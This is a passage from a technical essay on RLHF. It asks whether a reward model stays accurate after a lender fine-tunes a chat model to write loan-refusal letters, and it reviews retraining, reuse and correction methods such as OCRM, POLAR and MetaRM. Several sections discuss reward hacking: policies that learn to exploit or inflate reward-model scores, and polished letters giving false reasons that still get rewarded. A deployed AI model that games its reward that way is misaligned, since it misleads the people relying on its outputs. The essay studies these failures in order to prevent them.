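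*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of a social chat model that Meta built from Llama 3.1. After deploying each version, the team sampled its conversations, had annotators compare replies, retrained the reward models on the growing dataset and trained the next version. Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch of comparisons than its retrained successor. Seven of the eight versions launched between August 2024 and April 2025 increased user engagement, the team's target.

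Fresh prompts also helped. Nie and colleagues ran reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint on two sets of prompts. In a live test, the model trained on prompts from the latest version's conversations got 10.6% more engagement per active user than the model trained on prompts from earlier versions.

Version 12, the one failure, shows that regularly retraining a reward model doesn't make it safe to train against without limit. A reward model fitted to user conversations scored version 12's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Another, fitted to internal test conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time, and engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now tries to keep such win rates below 65% and treats a large disagreement between the two reward models as a warning.

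Chang and colleagues at Amazon used an open reward model without retraining it when they trained Rufus-Air, and their results improved. But their choice of prompts mattered. They found that the reward model struggled to consistently score responses to the broader, more complex instructions in the HelpSteer3 dataset during training, and they took their training prompts from Anthropic's published conversations instead.

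### When someone else has changed the policy

Anthropic and Meta could refresh their reward models because each controlled the whole training cycle. When someone else modifies the model, different parties control different parts of that cycle.

The original developer has the old comparisons and knows how to brief annotators, but it doesn't have the lender's weights or its applicants' questions, and may not even know that the lender changed the model. The lender has the weights and the questions, but probably not the old comparisons and sometimes not the reward model. For example, Meta's list of released Llama 2 models includes only the base and chat models. An outside auditor may only be able to send prompts and read the replies. Permission can be as much of an obstacle as access. Applicants' messages contain financial details that the lender may have no right to show to outside annotators,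 and a licence might restrict how the lender can use the developer's data.

Some of these gaps matter less than others. An auditor without the weights can still collect preference pairs, because that requires only the policy's outputs. The auditor would need the weights only to initialize the reward model from the modified policy, as Meta's practice would suggest.

The annotators are harder to replace. At Anthropic, about 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data. Nie and colleagues credit consistent guidelines for how well their old and new batches worked together. The lender has neither the people nor the guidelines, and it shouldn't want them if its lawyers want something different from what the developer's contractors liked. Its own compliance staff would then be the right judges, though their labels may contradict the old ones. But a reward model trained on their labels would measure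 how well the policy pleases the lender, so the auditor would need to commission some labels independently.

The lender may also change the model much more in one step than a developer usually does. Developers label each version's outputs before moving to the next, and Nie and colleagues deliberately kept their steps small. The lender might go from chat replies to formal letters in one training run, with no intermediate versions to label.

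Finally, a reward model trained only on pairs from the modified policy can't learn to reward behavior that the policy no longer shows. The credit-risk assistant in *SafeTune* refused none of the adversarial prompts about fair lending. Two samples from a policy like that will usually both be bad answers, and a label can only record which is less bad. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* describes the same problem in general terms. If a policy gives the best response a very low probability, sampling from it may never produce that response. The lender can address this with little extra work by including some of the original policy's responses in the comparisons. It should also choose the prompts deliberately, since Anthropic's five weeks of online data contained no new comparisons from adversarial testing.

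### How many labels it takes

The number of labels needed for retraining depends heavily on the collection method, so a lender may be able to retrain for less than Lambert's figure of about $500,000 for a small data contract.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, compared several training schedules at Google DeepMind using a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. In the offline version, all comparisons came from the starting policy and the team fitted the reward model once. In the most efficient version, they updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the team requested a label for the pair on which an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this version matched the offline version's result with 200,000. A simpler schedule, which refitted the reward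 model and the policy after every 25,600 comparisons, also did much better than the offline one.

However, no people took part. A larger reward model trained on human feedback supplied the labels and judged the final policies. Human annotators change their minds and get tired, so the saving could be smaller in practice. The starting policy was also an ordinary fine-tuned model, not one that a third party had modified to behave differently.

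Anthropic's 22,000 online comparisons and Meta's first batch of 5,561 give a rough sense of how many human labels retraining might need. A lender with one narrow task might need fewer, but none of these projects tested that. The lender would also have to set some labels aside for testing. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch, enough to measure an accuracy near 63% to within about 3 percentage points.

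Test labels need more care than training labels. Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested against one randomly chosen label per pair, the reward model was 59.0% accurate with or without training on the unanimous pairs. On test pairs where all three annotators agreed, that training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. Training on single labels worked just as well as training on unanimous pairs. The lender can therefore buy one label per training pair and use three annotators only for the test set.

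Having the existing reward model label new pairs also saves money. In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) sampled 64 responses per prompt from the policy, used an existing preference model to find the best and worst, and added the two as a training pair. This raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%, whereas doubling the human data typically adds about 1%. They also proved that if the existing model's preference probabilities are never off by more than ε, then with enough samples each label is correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This lower bound is 90% at ε = 0.05 and falls to zero at ε = 0.5.

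The lender may well be in the second situation. In the three-type example, the old reward model would almost always pick a polished letter with the wrong reason as the best of 64, and training on that label would reinforce the mistake. The lender could use synthetic pairs to extend a batch of human labels, but would need to collect those labels first.

### Feedback loops

Alternately retraining the reward model and the policy has its own risk, because each affects what the other learns. People compare responses the policy produces, the reward model learns from those comparisons, and the policy then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

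This loop corrects overrating more easily than underrating. If the reward model overrates a feature, the policy produces more of it, so annotators see it often and their labels can correct the score. If the reward model underrates a feature, the policy produces less of it, and annotators see too few examples to correct the score.

Suppose plain letters make up 20% of the lender's outputs and are as good as the rest, but the reward model scores them 0.1 too low. If the lender trains to the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective, measuring the penalty from its latest policy, each round changes the share p of plain letters by

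$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}}\; e^{-0.1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.05, the share of plain letters drops to 3.3% after one round, 0.46% after two and 0.06% after three. A random sample of 2,000 pairs for labelling would include about 800 plain letters before the first round, 131 after it, 18 after the second and two or three after the third. The lender has to catch this error early or get plain letters from another source.

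Developers have run into several versions of the problem. Touvron and colleagues at Meta trained the third RLHF version of Llama 2-Chat only on samples from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. They fixed this by bringing back the best samples from all earlier versions. In *CharacterFlywheel*, emoji use rose sharply around versions 11 and 12, until the team changed its annotation guidelines and data. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) builds preference pairs from a policy's responses before and after each update. Policies did worse when the reward model trained on those pairs alone than when it also trained on earlier preference data.

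Changing the reward model continuously adds another difficulty. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that a fixed reward model gives the policy a stationary objective. Anthropic's procedure keeps that advantage by replacing the reward model only between rounds. Asghari and colleagues updated theirs during training. They report that earlier algorithms that did this improved for a while and then collapsed, and that they prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal.

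Varied data helps prevent the loss of responses that the reward model underrates. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to several versions of the policy at once, because RLHF tends to make a single policy's replies more alike. Variety doesn't correct annotators' errors, though. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful, but they still often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. The lender's annotators could similarly prefer a polished letter that gives a plausible but false reason. If they don't check the loan file, every new round of labels will reward such letters again.

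## The case for reusing the reward model unchanged

Retraining costs money and can reinforce annotators' mistakes, so the lender is better off avoiding it if the old reward model can already score the new letters correctly. One can argue that it can, because a reward model's input is only a prompt and a response, with no information about who wrote the response. A letter that gives the true reason for refusing a loan is equally good whether the original policy, the modified policy or a clerk wrote it. A reward model that has learned what makes such letters good should therefore score it correctly in all three cases.

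Fine-tuning can produce very large importance weights, but supporters of reuse can reply that these don't matter if the reward model's errors are small everywhere. The developer's old test pairs can't show whether they are. Better evidence comes from studies that applied a finished reward model to policies whose outputs it wasn't trained on.

### Choosing among another agent's attempts

In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this with agents, which are language models that act step by step in an environment such as a shopping website or a text game. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on demonstrations of three tasks, let it explore many branching sequences of actions, and recorded how well each branch ended. They trained a reward model, also built from Llama-3-8B, to predict the average final result reached from any intermediate state. Every state in the reward model's training data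 came from that one fine-tuned agent.

Xia and colleagues then used the reward model, without further training, to guide five other policies. Each policy made five attempts at each task, and the reward model picked one. The table compares the picked attempt with a single greedy attempt, in which the policy always takes its most probable next token. Scores are averages over nine tasks, six of them new to the reward model. They calculated the gains before rounding.

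| Policy | Greedy attempt | Best of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 |
| AgentGen | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 |

AgentGen is the most relevant row for the lender. Another team made it for its own purposes by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on synthetic data. It therefore shares a base model with the policy that supplied the reward model's training data, but its outputs had changed in ways absent from that data. The lender's policy is more closely related to the reward model's original policy, because it was fine-tuned from that policy itself. However, the lender's lawyers also changed the standard for success, which AgentGen's makers couldn't do because the environment determines whether an agent succeeded.

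Extra attempts alone probably don't explain the gains. When an untrained 8-billion-parameter model chose among five attempts by the ordinary Llama-3-8B, the average was 52.1, slightly below the 52.7 of a greedy attempt. The trained reward model raised the average to 61.5.

The averages hide some failures. AgentGen improved on seven of the nine tasks but got worse at science experiments, one of the three tasks the reward model was trained on. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 80.0 to 48.3 on ToolQuery, a test of looking up facts with software tools.

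Yazdani, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2025), in *MASPRM*, studied teams of agents that pass messages, with roles such as planner, solver and checker. Their reward model scores the conversation after each message, so that a search can continue the most promising branches. They trained it on conversations between Qwen2.5-1.5B agents, using only the correctness of the final answers as labels, then replaced the agents with Llama 3.2 3B without changing the reward model. On two maths and two multiple-choice benchmarks, search guided by the reward model beat search guided by the agents' own probabilities (policy likelihood) by 8.7 to 13.0 points.

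With the original Qwen agents, the same reward model had beaten that baseline by 9.0 to 20.4 points. Changing the agents reduced the average gain from 13.4 to 10.4 points, so roughly three-quarters of it remained, although the two kinds of agent start from different levels. The average gain was lower still, at 7.6 points, when Yazdani and colleagues kept the Qwen agents but used a reward model trained on a different benchmark in the same field. The lender has changed both the writer and the task, and these results suggest that it should worry more about the task.

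### Training against a frozen reward model

In these experiments the reward model only selected outputs. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* includes a small test of using one for training. The team had updated a reward model twice to keep up with a changing Llama-3-8B policy. They then used it to label preference pairs for training Mistral-7B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to labelled pairs without a separate reinforcement learning stage. Mistral's length-adjusted win rate on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 46.8%, 4.8 points higher than with the reward model from before the updates.

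Updating the reward model helped, as advocates of retraining would expect, but the benefit carried over to a policy from another family, which supports reuse. Even without updates, the reward model raised Mistral's win rate from 19.4% to 42.0%. This was an easy test, though, because with only one round of DPO, the reward model didn't have to score responses from a policy that had already learned from its scores.

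Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, ran the most direct test. Their reward model is a language model of about 26 billion parameters, built on Qwen3.8-27B, which reads a maths problem and a solution and gives a probability that the final answer is correct. They asked it each question with the options in both orders and averaged the results, to remove any preference for the first option. Then they calibrated the probability p, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 would be correct, with a formula that has only two adjustable numbers:

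$$R = \sigma\!\left(a \log\frac{p}{1-p} + b\right)$$

They fitted a and b on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku) and changed nothing afterwards.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, which Agnihotri and Kapoor trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition maths problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and makes those scoring above the group's average more likely. The KL penalty was very light (β = 0.001), so it did little to keep the policy near its starting point. They checked each of the 25,600 sampled answers against an answer key, but the results did not affect the reward.

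Throughout training, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the share of answers that were correct. The reward model therefore slightly underrated the policy, and the policy did not learn to inflate its scores. The reward model scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one about 96% of the time.

On MATH500, a test set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training on the answer key itself gave 76.9%. Random rewards gave 72.8%, an important control because Qwen models sometimes improve at maths even under random rewards. The policy's answers also grew about a quarter longer, but they grew by almost the same amount in the answer-key run, which suggests the extra length didn't come from exploiting the reward model.

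Agnihotri and Kapoor also found that this reward model was unreliable on problems the starting policy usually got wrong. They trained the same starting policy for 50 steps on only those 1,758 problems, this time adding partial credit for correct steps. The reward model gave the policy's answers a 28% chance of being correct on average, but only 17% were. The trained policy's accuracy on MATH500 reached 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when trained with the answer key, a difference within the noise.

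A change in how often the policy succeeds could explain much of this. Of the answers used for calibration, 36% were correct. If correct and incorrect answers look the same to the reward model as before and only their proportions change, Bayes' rule requires multiplying the odds by the new odds of success divided by the old:

$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.36/0.64} \approx 0.36$$

A score of 0.50 should then drop to 0.27. By the same reasoning, scores should be too low when the policy succeeds more often than the calibration models did. That fits the first run, where the starting policy solved most problems in at least half of its attempts. A lender whose fine-tuning made bad letters more common should therefore expect the old scores to be too high on average, even if nobody has exploited the reward model. The correction would not change the ranking, which held up fairly well on the hard problems, where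 the correct answer scored higher in 89% of random pairs.

These are strong results for a frozen reward model, but they come from one training run per reward, in one subject. The reward model was about 15 times the size of the policy, and both belong to the Qwen family. Agnihotri and Kapoor acknowledge that much of the benefit may come from a strong judge teaching a weak policy. A lender using an ordinary reward model about the size of its policy wouldn't have that advantage.

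### Why judgement might carry over

Some reward models may transfer well because their developers trained them on many policies. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, built one called POLAR by first teaching it to tell policies apart. For each prompt x, one policy wrote two responses, a₁ and a₂, and another policy wrote b. The reward model scores pairs of responses, and its loss falls when it gives the pair from the same policy a higher score:

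$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(R(x, a_1, a_2) - R(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

The training text came from 184 policies, counting 78 checkpoints of one model separately. This stage required no human labels. Dou and colleagues then fine-tuned the reward model on people's rankings, so that similarity to a good response would count for more than similarity of style. To use POLAR, a developer supplies a reference answer for each prompt, and POLAR scores how closely a new response matches it.

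Dou and colleagues trained four policies with PPO against the 7-billion-parameter version, which raised their averages on 20 benchmarks by 6 to 9 points. InternLM3-8B's average rose from 56.5 to 63.2. It reached only 60.8 when trained with a version of the reward model that lacked the policy-comparison stage, so that stage helped. But three of the four policies were among the 184, as were checkpoints of the fourth's base model, so the experiment is weaker evidence about unfamiliar policies than it first appears.

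The lender might still like the reference answers because they let it apply a new standard without retraining the reward model. If its lawyers wrote the references, POLAR would compare each letter with one that meets their standard. But someone would have to write a reference for every training prompt, and a letter can closely resemble a good one while giving the wrong reason.

For comparison, Dou and colleagues also trained the same four policies against five ordinary reward models. The policy's average score rose in 18 of the 20 combinations, by up to 4.0 points, stayed the same in one, and fell by 0.2 points in the other. This is fairly good evidence that reward models can train policies they weren't built for, but the averages again hide some large losses. Training against InternLM2-Reward-7B lowered Llama-3.1-8B's coding score from 70.7 to 59.2, even though its overall average rose slightly.

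The case for reusing a general language model that judges against a written rubric is different. Nobody fitted it to the original policy's outputs, so the usual reason for staleness doesn't apply. People can also edit the rubric when what counts as good changes. The lender could replace "warm and full explanation" with "states only the legally required reasons, and each reason matches the loan file".

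Major developers now use judges that generate text. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4 uses a rubric-guided judge in place of reward models that output a single score, and Kimi K3 uses a judge that writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament. They add that neither developer reports whether its judge's scores are calibrated. These judges also generate text for every response they assess, so training against them takes a lot of compute.

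DeepSeek uses the policy itself as the judge. A lender that did the same would change its judge every time it fine-tuned its policy. It would be safer to use an untouched copy of the original model, or a stronger model, as the judge. The results for the untrained 8-billion-parameter model in Xia and colleagues' experiment suggest that a rubric can't make up for a weak judge.

### The policy-coverage argument

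Huang and colleagues, in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, give a theoretical reason to keep old reward models even if their scores are inaccurate. They argue that an old reward model is valuable if training against it produces a policy that often writes the responses the best policy would write, because people can then label those responses and the labels will be informative.

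Let Q be true quality, on a scale from 0 to M, and define a policy's value as its average quality minus the usual KL penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Q] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π_ref is the starting policy. The best policy, π\*, is π_ref with each response's probability multiplied by exp(Q/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Training to the optimum against an old reward model gives a policy of the same form, with R in place of Q.

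Substituting π\* into the definition of value gives

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

so a policy of nearly the highest value must be close to π\* in KL divergence. What matters for labelling is coverage, which depends on the ratio u = π\*/π. If u is very large for some responses, π rarely writes things that π\* writes often. The coverage coefficient C is the average of u² under π, the same kind of quantity as E[w²] earlier. Since u averages 1,

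$$C - 1 = \mathbb{E}_\pi[(u-1)^2], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[u - 1 - \log u]$$

The penalty's cap of exp(M/β) on any change in probability applies to both policies, so u is at most exp(2M/β). The ratio of (u−1)² to u − 1 − log u increases with u, so its value at that maximum limits how far C can exceed 1:

$$C \le 1 + \kappa\big(e^{2M/\beta}\big)\,\frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{\beta}, \qquad \kappa(z) = \frac{(z-1)^2}{z - 1 - \log z}$$

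When the objective includes a KL penalty, the closer a policy's value is to the best possible, the better the policy covers the best policy's responses. This isn't true without the penalty. Suppose two responses are almost equally good and a policy always writes the slightly worse one. Its value is nearly perfect, but people who label its outputs will never see the better response.

Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer with several old reward models should train a policy on each, estimate the policies' values, and collect new labels on responses from the best policy. The developer also keeps training a separate policy on the new labels, and stops using the old reward models once that policy outperforms the ones trained on them.

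The guarantee is informative only when the penalty is strong. With M = 1, β = 1 and a value gap of 0.1, C is at most about 1.9. With β = 0.05 and the same M and gap, C can be as large as 5 × 10¹⁷. The argument therefore supports trying an old reward model more than it guarantees a good result.

They ran a small experiment, training T5-small, an 80-million-parameter model, to summarise news articles, with a larger reward model in place of people. The old scorers were two measures of similarity to a reference summary and the probabilities from two larger T5 models. After three rounds, the policy's summaries won 54.0% of comparisons with those of a policy trained without the old scorers. The procedure had stopped using the old scorers by the third round.

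This supports reusing the old reward model as a head start on retraining, since the method collects new labels throughout. The lender could compare win rates, as the method does. It would train a trial copy of its policy against the old reward model, then have its compliance staff compare the copy's letters with the current ones. If the staff usually prefer the copy's letters, those letters are worth including in the next batch to be labeled.

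### Selection, short runs and checkable answers

Most of the successes involved only weak optimization against the reward model. Best-of-five sampling can raise an attempt's probability at most fivefold, far less than training can. Xia and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work, and Yazdani and colleagues used their reward model only for search. RewardBench 2's warning about mismatched lineages concerned PPO training. The DPO test on Mistral lasted one round, and Agnihotri and Kapoor's longest run was 100 steps.

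Most of these tasks also have answers that a program can check. A maths answer is right or wrong regardless of who wrote or reads it, which fits the idea that quality belongs to the response. But the quality of a loan letter depends on facts outside the letter. The same text could be correct for an applicant refused for low income and false for one refused for missed payments. A reward model given only the applicant's question and the letter must score both cases the same, however well it was trained. Before reusing an old reward model, the lender would at least have to add the relevant facts from the loan file to the prompt, and the reward model may never have learned to check a letter against them.

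Checkable tasks also made the failures easy to find. Xia and colleagues could tell that their reward model hurt Qwen2.5-14B on ToolQuery because the benchmark checks whether each lookup succeeded. No program exists to check loan letters this way, so the lender could have a similar loss in quality without seeing any change in the scores.

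## The case for correcting the reward model without new labels

A frozen reward model keeps its errors, and retraining it in the usual way means paying for new labels. Some researchers argue that a developer can avoid both problems by making better use of the labels it already has. A few of the old preference pairs involve the kinds of response that the modified policy now writes, but the reward model learned little from them because they made up so little of its training data.

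In the three-type example, about 39 of every 1,000 old pairs compare a polished letter giving the wrong reason with something better. People labelled those pairs correctly, but the reward model can get all 39 wrong and still look accurate. Without collecting new labels, the developer can multiply each pair's loss by its importance weight, which raises those pairs' share of the total weight from 4% to 48%, the same as their share among fresh pairs from the modified policy.

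Ackermann and colleagues turned this idea into a training method, Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM).

### Why more old data doesn't help

Suppose a reward model is given only the letter and not the loan file, so it can't distinguish a true reason from a false one. It can learn only how many points higher to score a polished letter than a plain one. People prefer the polished letter if its reason is true and the plain one otherwise.

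If 80% of the original policy's polished letters gave the true reason, polished letters won 80% of the old comparisons. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches that share, so training gives a reward gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 between polished and unpolished letters. Another million old comparisons would not change this gap.

Now suppose that only 30% of the modified policy's polished letters give the true reason. The best gap for its letters is log(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. On new pairs, the average loss is 1.19 with the old gap and 0.61 with the best one.

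Ackermann and colleagues make the same argument for reward models in general. Let θ° be the settings that minimise the expected loss on the original policy's pairs, and θ\* the settings that minimise it on the current policy's pairs. By definition,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta^\circ) \ge L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*)$$

Ordinary training approaches θ° as the data grow, so even unlimited data won't lead it to θ\*. This argument holds only if the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly. A reward model that could recognise false reasons would learn from unlimited old pairs how to score both kinds of letter, and would need no weights.

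Weights fix the simple case. Polished letters with a true reason get a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and those with a false reason get 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. Polished letters then win 0.8 × 0.375 = 30% of the weighted comparisons, and training on the old labels gives a gap of −0.85. But the correction is crude, because weighting can only find the best compromise available to the model. The reward model now gives a lower score to every polished letter, including those that give the true reason.

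### The weighted loss and its error bound

For N old pairs, OCRM chooses the settings that minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j \cdot \Big(-\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(\text{chosen}_j) - R_\theta(\text{rejected}_j)\big)\Big)$$

where each weight is the product of the two responses' probability ratios. Call the result θ̃. Ackermann and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{new}}(\tilde\theta) - L_{\text{new}}(\theta^*) \;\le\; 4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

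W is the largest possible weight on a pair, and C is the largest possible loss on a pair. The Rademacher complexity 𝔎 = ℜ_N measures how well reward models of this kind can fit random labels on N pairs. Both terms go to zero as N grows, so the weighted estimate is consistent.

However, both terms are also proportional to W and typically shrink like 1/√N, so a developer needs about W² times as many pairs to get the same guarantee as without weights. In the three-type example, a pair of polished letters with wrong reasons has a weight of 30 × 30 = 900, so the developer would need about 810,000 times as many pairs.

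Ackermann and colleagues had 278,496 pairs. With δ = 0.05 and every weight equal to 1, the second term would be about 0.005C. If the largest weight were 900, it would be 4.6C, which guarantees nothing because the difference in loss can't exceed C.

### The retraining schedule

In theory, the developer should retrain the reward model after every update to the policy. That would take far too much computing, so Ackermann and colleagues worked in rounds. They fitted a reward model in the ordinary way and trained the policy against it on 100,000 sampled responses. They then calculated how probable each old response was under the current and original policies, and used those probabilities to weight the same pairs. They retrained the reward model on the weighted pairs and trained the policy on another 100,000 samples.

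At the start of each new round, they also reset PPO's value function, which predicts the scores the policy will get, and began measuring the KL penalty from the current policy, since the new reward model should be accurate near it.

They first tried this on a toy problem where each action is a point on a plane. The reward model was a network with only four hidden units, and they used the raw weights. Three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum, while ordinary PPO improved at first and then got worse. This fits the theory well, because a reward model this small can't be accurate for all actions at once.

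The language experiments used a larger "gold" reward model, instead of people, to label the original pairs and later to judge the trained policies' responses against reference responses. The policies came from two open model families, Pythia and Qwen.

| Task and policy | Win rate, ordinary training | Win rate, OCRM (three rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
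| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, and the others come from single runs. Longer training doesn't explain the improvement on summaries, because PPO and three-round OCRM both used 300,000 samples. Two rounds of OCRM, with 200,000 samples, already reached 71.4% on Pythia 1B. However, OCRM took about a fifth more computing time, 653 minutes versus 549. The improvement also appeared when GPT-4.1 nano replaced the gold reward model as labeller and judge, with the win rate rising from 57.0% to 70.4%.

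### How much of the gain comes from the weights

Raw weights for whole responses vary enormously, so Ackermann and colleagues flattened them in every language experiment by raising them to the power 0.001. A pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more probable would then get a weight of e^0.1, or about 1.1. In their main runs, they also divided by a mixture of the old and new probabilities:

$$w = \left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{0.9\,P_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,P_{\text{new}}}\right)^{0.001} \le\; 10^{0.001} \approx 1.002$$

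No pair could have a weight above about 1.002, and a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times less probable would still have a weight of about 0.90. The "corrected" reward model therefore trained on almost the same loss as the original. In the example of the polished and plain letters, weights this flat would move the gap from 1.386 to 1.384, when the correct value is −0.85. Whole responses have much larger ratios than this example, but even a difference of 100 nats between the two kinds of letter would shift the gap by only about 0.1.

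Ackermann and colleagues say that for their 106-token chat responses, an exponent of 0.001 roughly gives the geometric mean of the token-level ratios. That mean would need an exponent of 1/106, or about 0.009, so their weights are closer to uniform than the geometric mean would make them.

A two-round test without the mixture showed no sign that stronger weights help. Exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, all above PPO's 64.4%. Over that range, the weight of a pair that had become e¹⁰⁰ times more probable rises from 1.1 to 20. If the weights were responsible for the gain, stronger ones might be expected to do better, at least until noise dominated.

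An ablation on Pythia 1B summaries, with one random seed, suggests where much of the gain came from:

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the KL penalty measured from a recent policy | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the KL reference while keeping the original reward model produced 7.9 points of the 12.1-point gain. The remaining 4.2 points are not much more than the standard deviation between seeds, which was roughly 2 to 3 points in the main Pythia 1B runs.

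Even those 4.2 points may not come from the weights. Ackermann and colleagues did not run the obvious control of retraining the reward model on the same schedule with every weight set to 1. A second reward model could help just because it makes slightly different mistakes, which the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit. So OCRM looks like a good training recipe, but its language results are weak evidence that weighting can extract information about new outputs from old pairs.

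### Learning from unlabelled outputs

Other methods try to learn from the new policy's outputs without new human labels. One is RLP, which Lang, Huang and Li (2024) describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*. It starts after an ordinary RLHF run. They sampled ten responses to each prompt from the policy and used a small language model to group those with the same meaning. If the largest group contained at least half the responses, they labelled its highest-scoring member as better than a random response from outside the group. They added these pairs to the human-labelled ones, retrained the reward model, and trained the policy again from the SFT model.

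On the AlpacaFarm chat benchmark, this raised the policy's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 46.8% to 50.2%. The generated labels were only 59% accurate, compared with 56% when the reward model ranked two samples. A second version of RLP used no generated labels. It trained the reward model's internal representation to keep what two responses to the same prompt have in common and discard the rest, and its win rate was 49.1%. This seems a strange objective for a model meant to tell such responses apart, though the human pairs presumably keep it from discarding too much.

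RLP treats the most common answer as the best one, which is dangerous after someone else has fine-tuned the model. If most of the lender's letters about an applicant give the same wrong reason, RLP will label that reason as preferred. It would have the same problem with the discriminatory answers from *SafeTune*'s credit-risk assistant. RLP also did worse than PPO (57.1% compared with 62.9%) when Ackermann and colleagues reimplemented it for Pythia 1B summaries, although they trained it on a third fewer samples.

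Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, started from a different symptom. As a policy trains, the reward model's scores for its responses to the same prompt bunch together, which leaves PPO with less to learn from. Let J measure how far apart those scores are and L be the usual loss on the old pairs. Each training step has two parts:

$$\theta' = \theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla J(\theta), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla L(\theta')$$

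The first part temporarily adjusts the reward model's settings to spread out the scores of new responses. The second calculates the gradient on old pairs at the adjusted settings and applies it to the original ones. To a first approximation, this adds ε∇L·∇J to the loss, which favours settings where learning from the old pairs also separates the new responses.

In tests with Llama 2 7B and Anthropic's helpfulness data, GPT-4 preferred the trained policy to the SFT model in 39% of comparisons after one round. This rose to 73% after three rounds, then fell to 67% after four. The third-round policy beat ordinary PPO in 65% of comparisons, lost in 5%, and tied in the rest. Dou and colleagues picked the best round for that comparison, which somewhat favors their method.

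Spreading scores apart helps only if they end up in the right order. In the three-type example, the reward model already separates the letters clearly but ranks the worst one first. Close scores can also be correct, because a policy's responses often become more alike during training.

Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, used domain adaptation, which trains a model to treat labelled data from one setting and unlabelled data from another alike. Their reward model, DIAL, has an extra output called a critic, which learns to tell from the model's internal representations which setting the data came from. The rest of the model learns representations that the critic can't tell apart, while still predicting the available labels.

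DIAL worked best when the content stayed the same. Wu and Choudhury trained it on English preference pairs and unlabelled translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Its accuracy on translated test pairs averaged 66.1%, compared with 62.1% without adaptation, which is about as good as training on labelled translations. In a harder test, they moved from scoring short argument fragments to scoring whole student essays. The correlation with the true scores rose from 0.52 to 0.58, while training on labelled essays gave 0.86.

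The lender's move from chat replies to formal letters is probably closer to the essay test. DIAL also has a particular problem when fine-tuning makes bad responses more common. In the three-type example, the bad letters make up 2% of old responses and 60% of new ones. If the old and new representations become indistinguishable, most of the new bad letters must have representations like those of old responses that were good.

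### Reading the policy's hidden states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that gives the reward model the policy's hidden states as additional input. These are the internal representations the policy computes while processing a prompt and response. The case for reuse relied on the reward model having no information about which policy wrote a response, and R2M deliberately provides such information.

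There is some reason to think hidden states could help. Huang and colleagues sorted responses by hand into those that exploited the reward model and those that did not. The hidden states' average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

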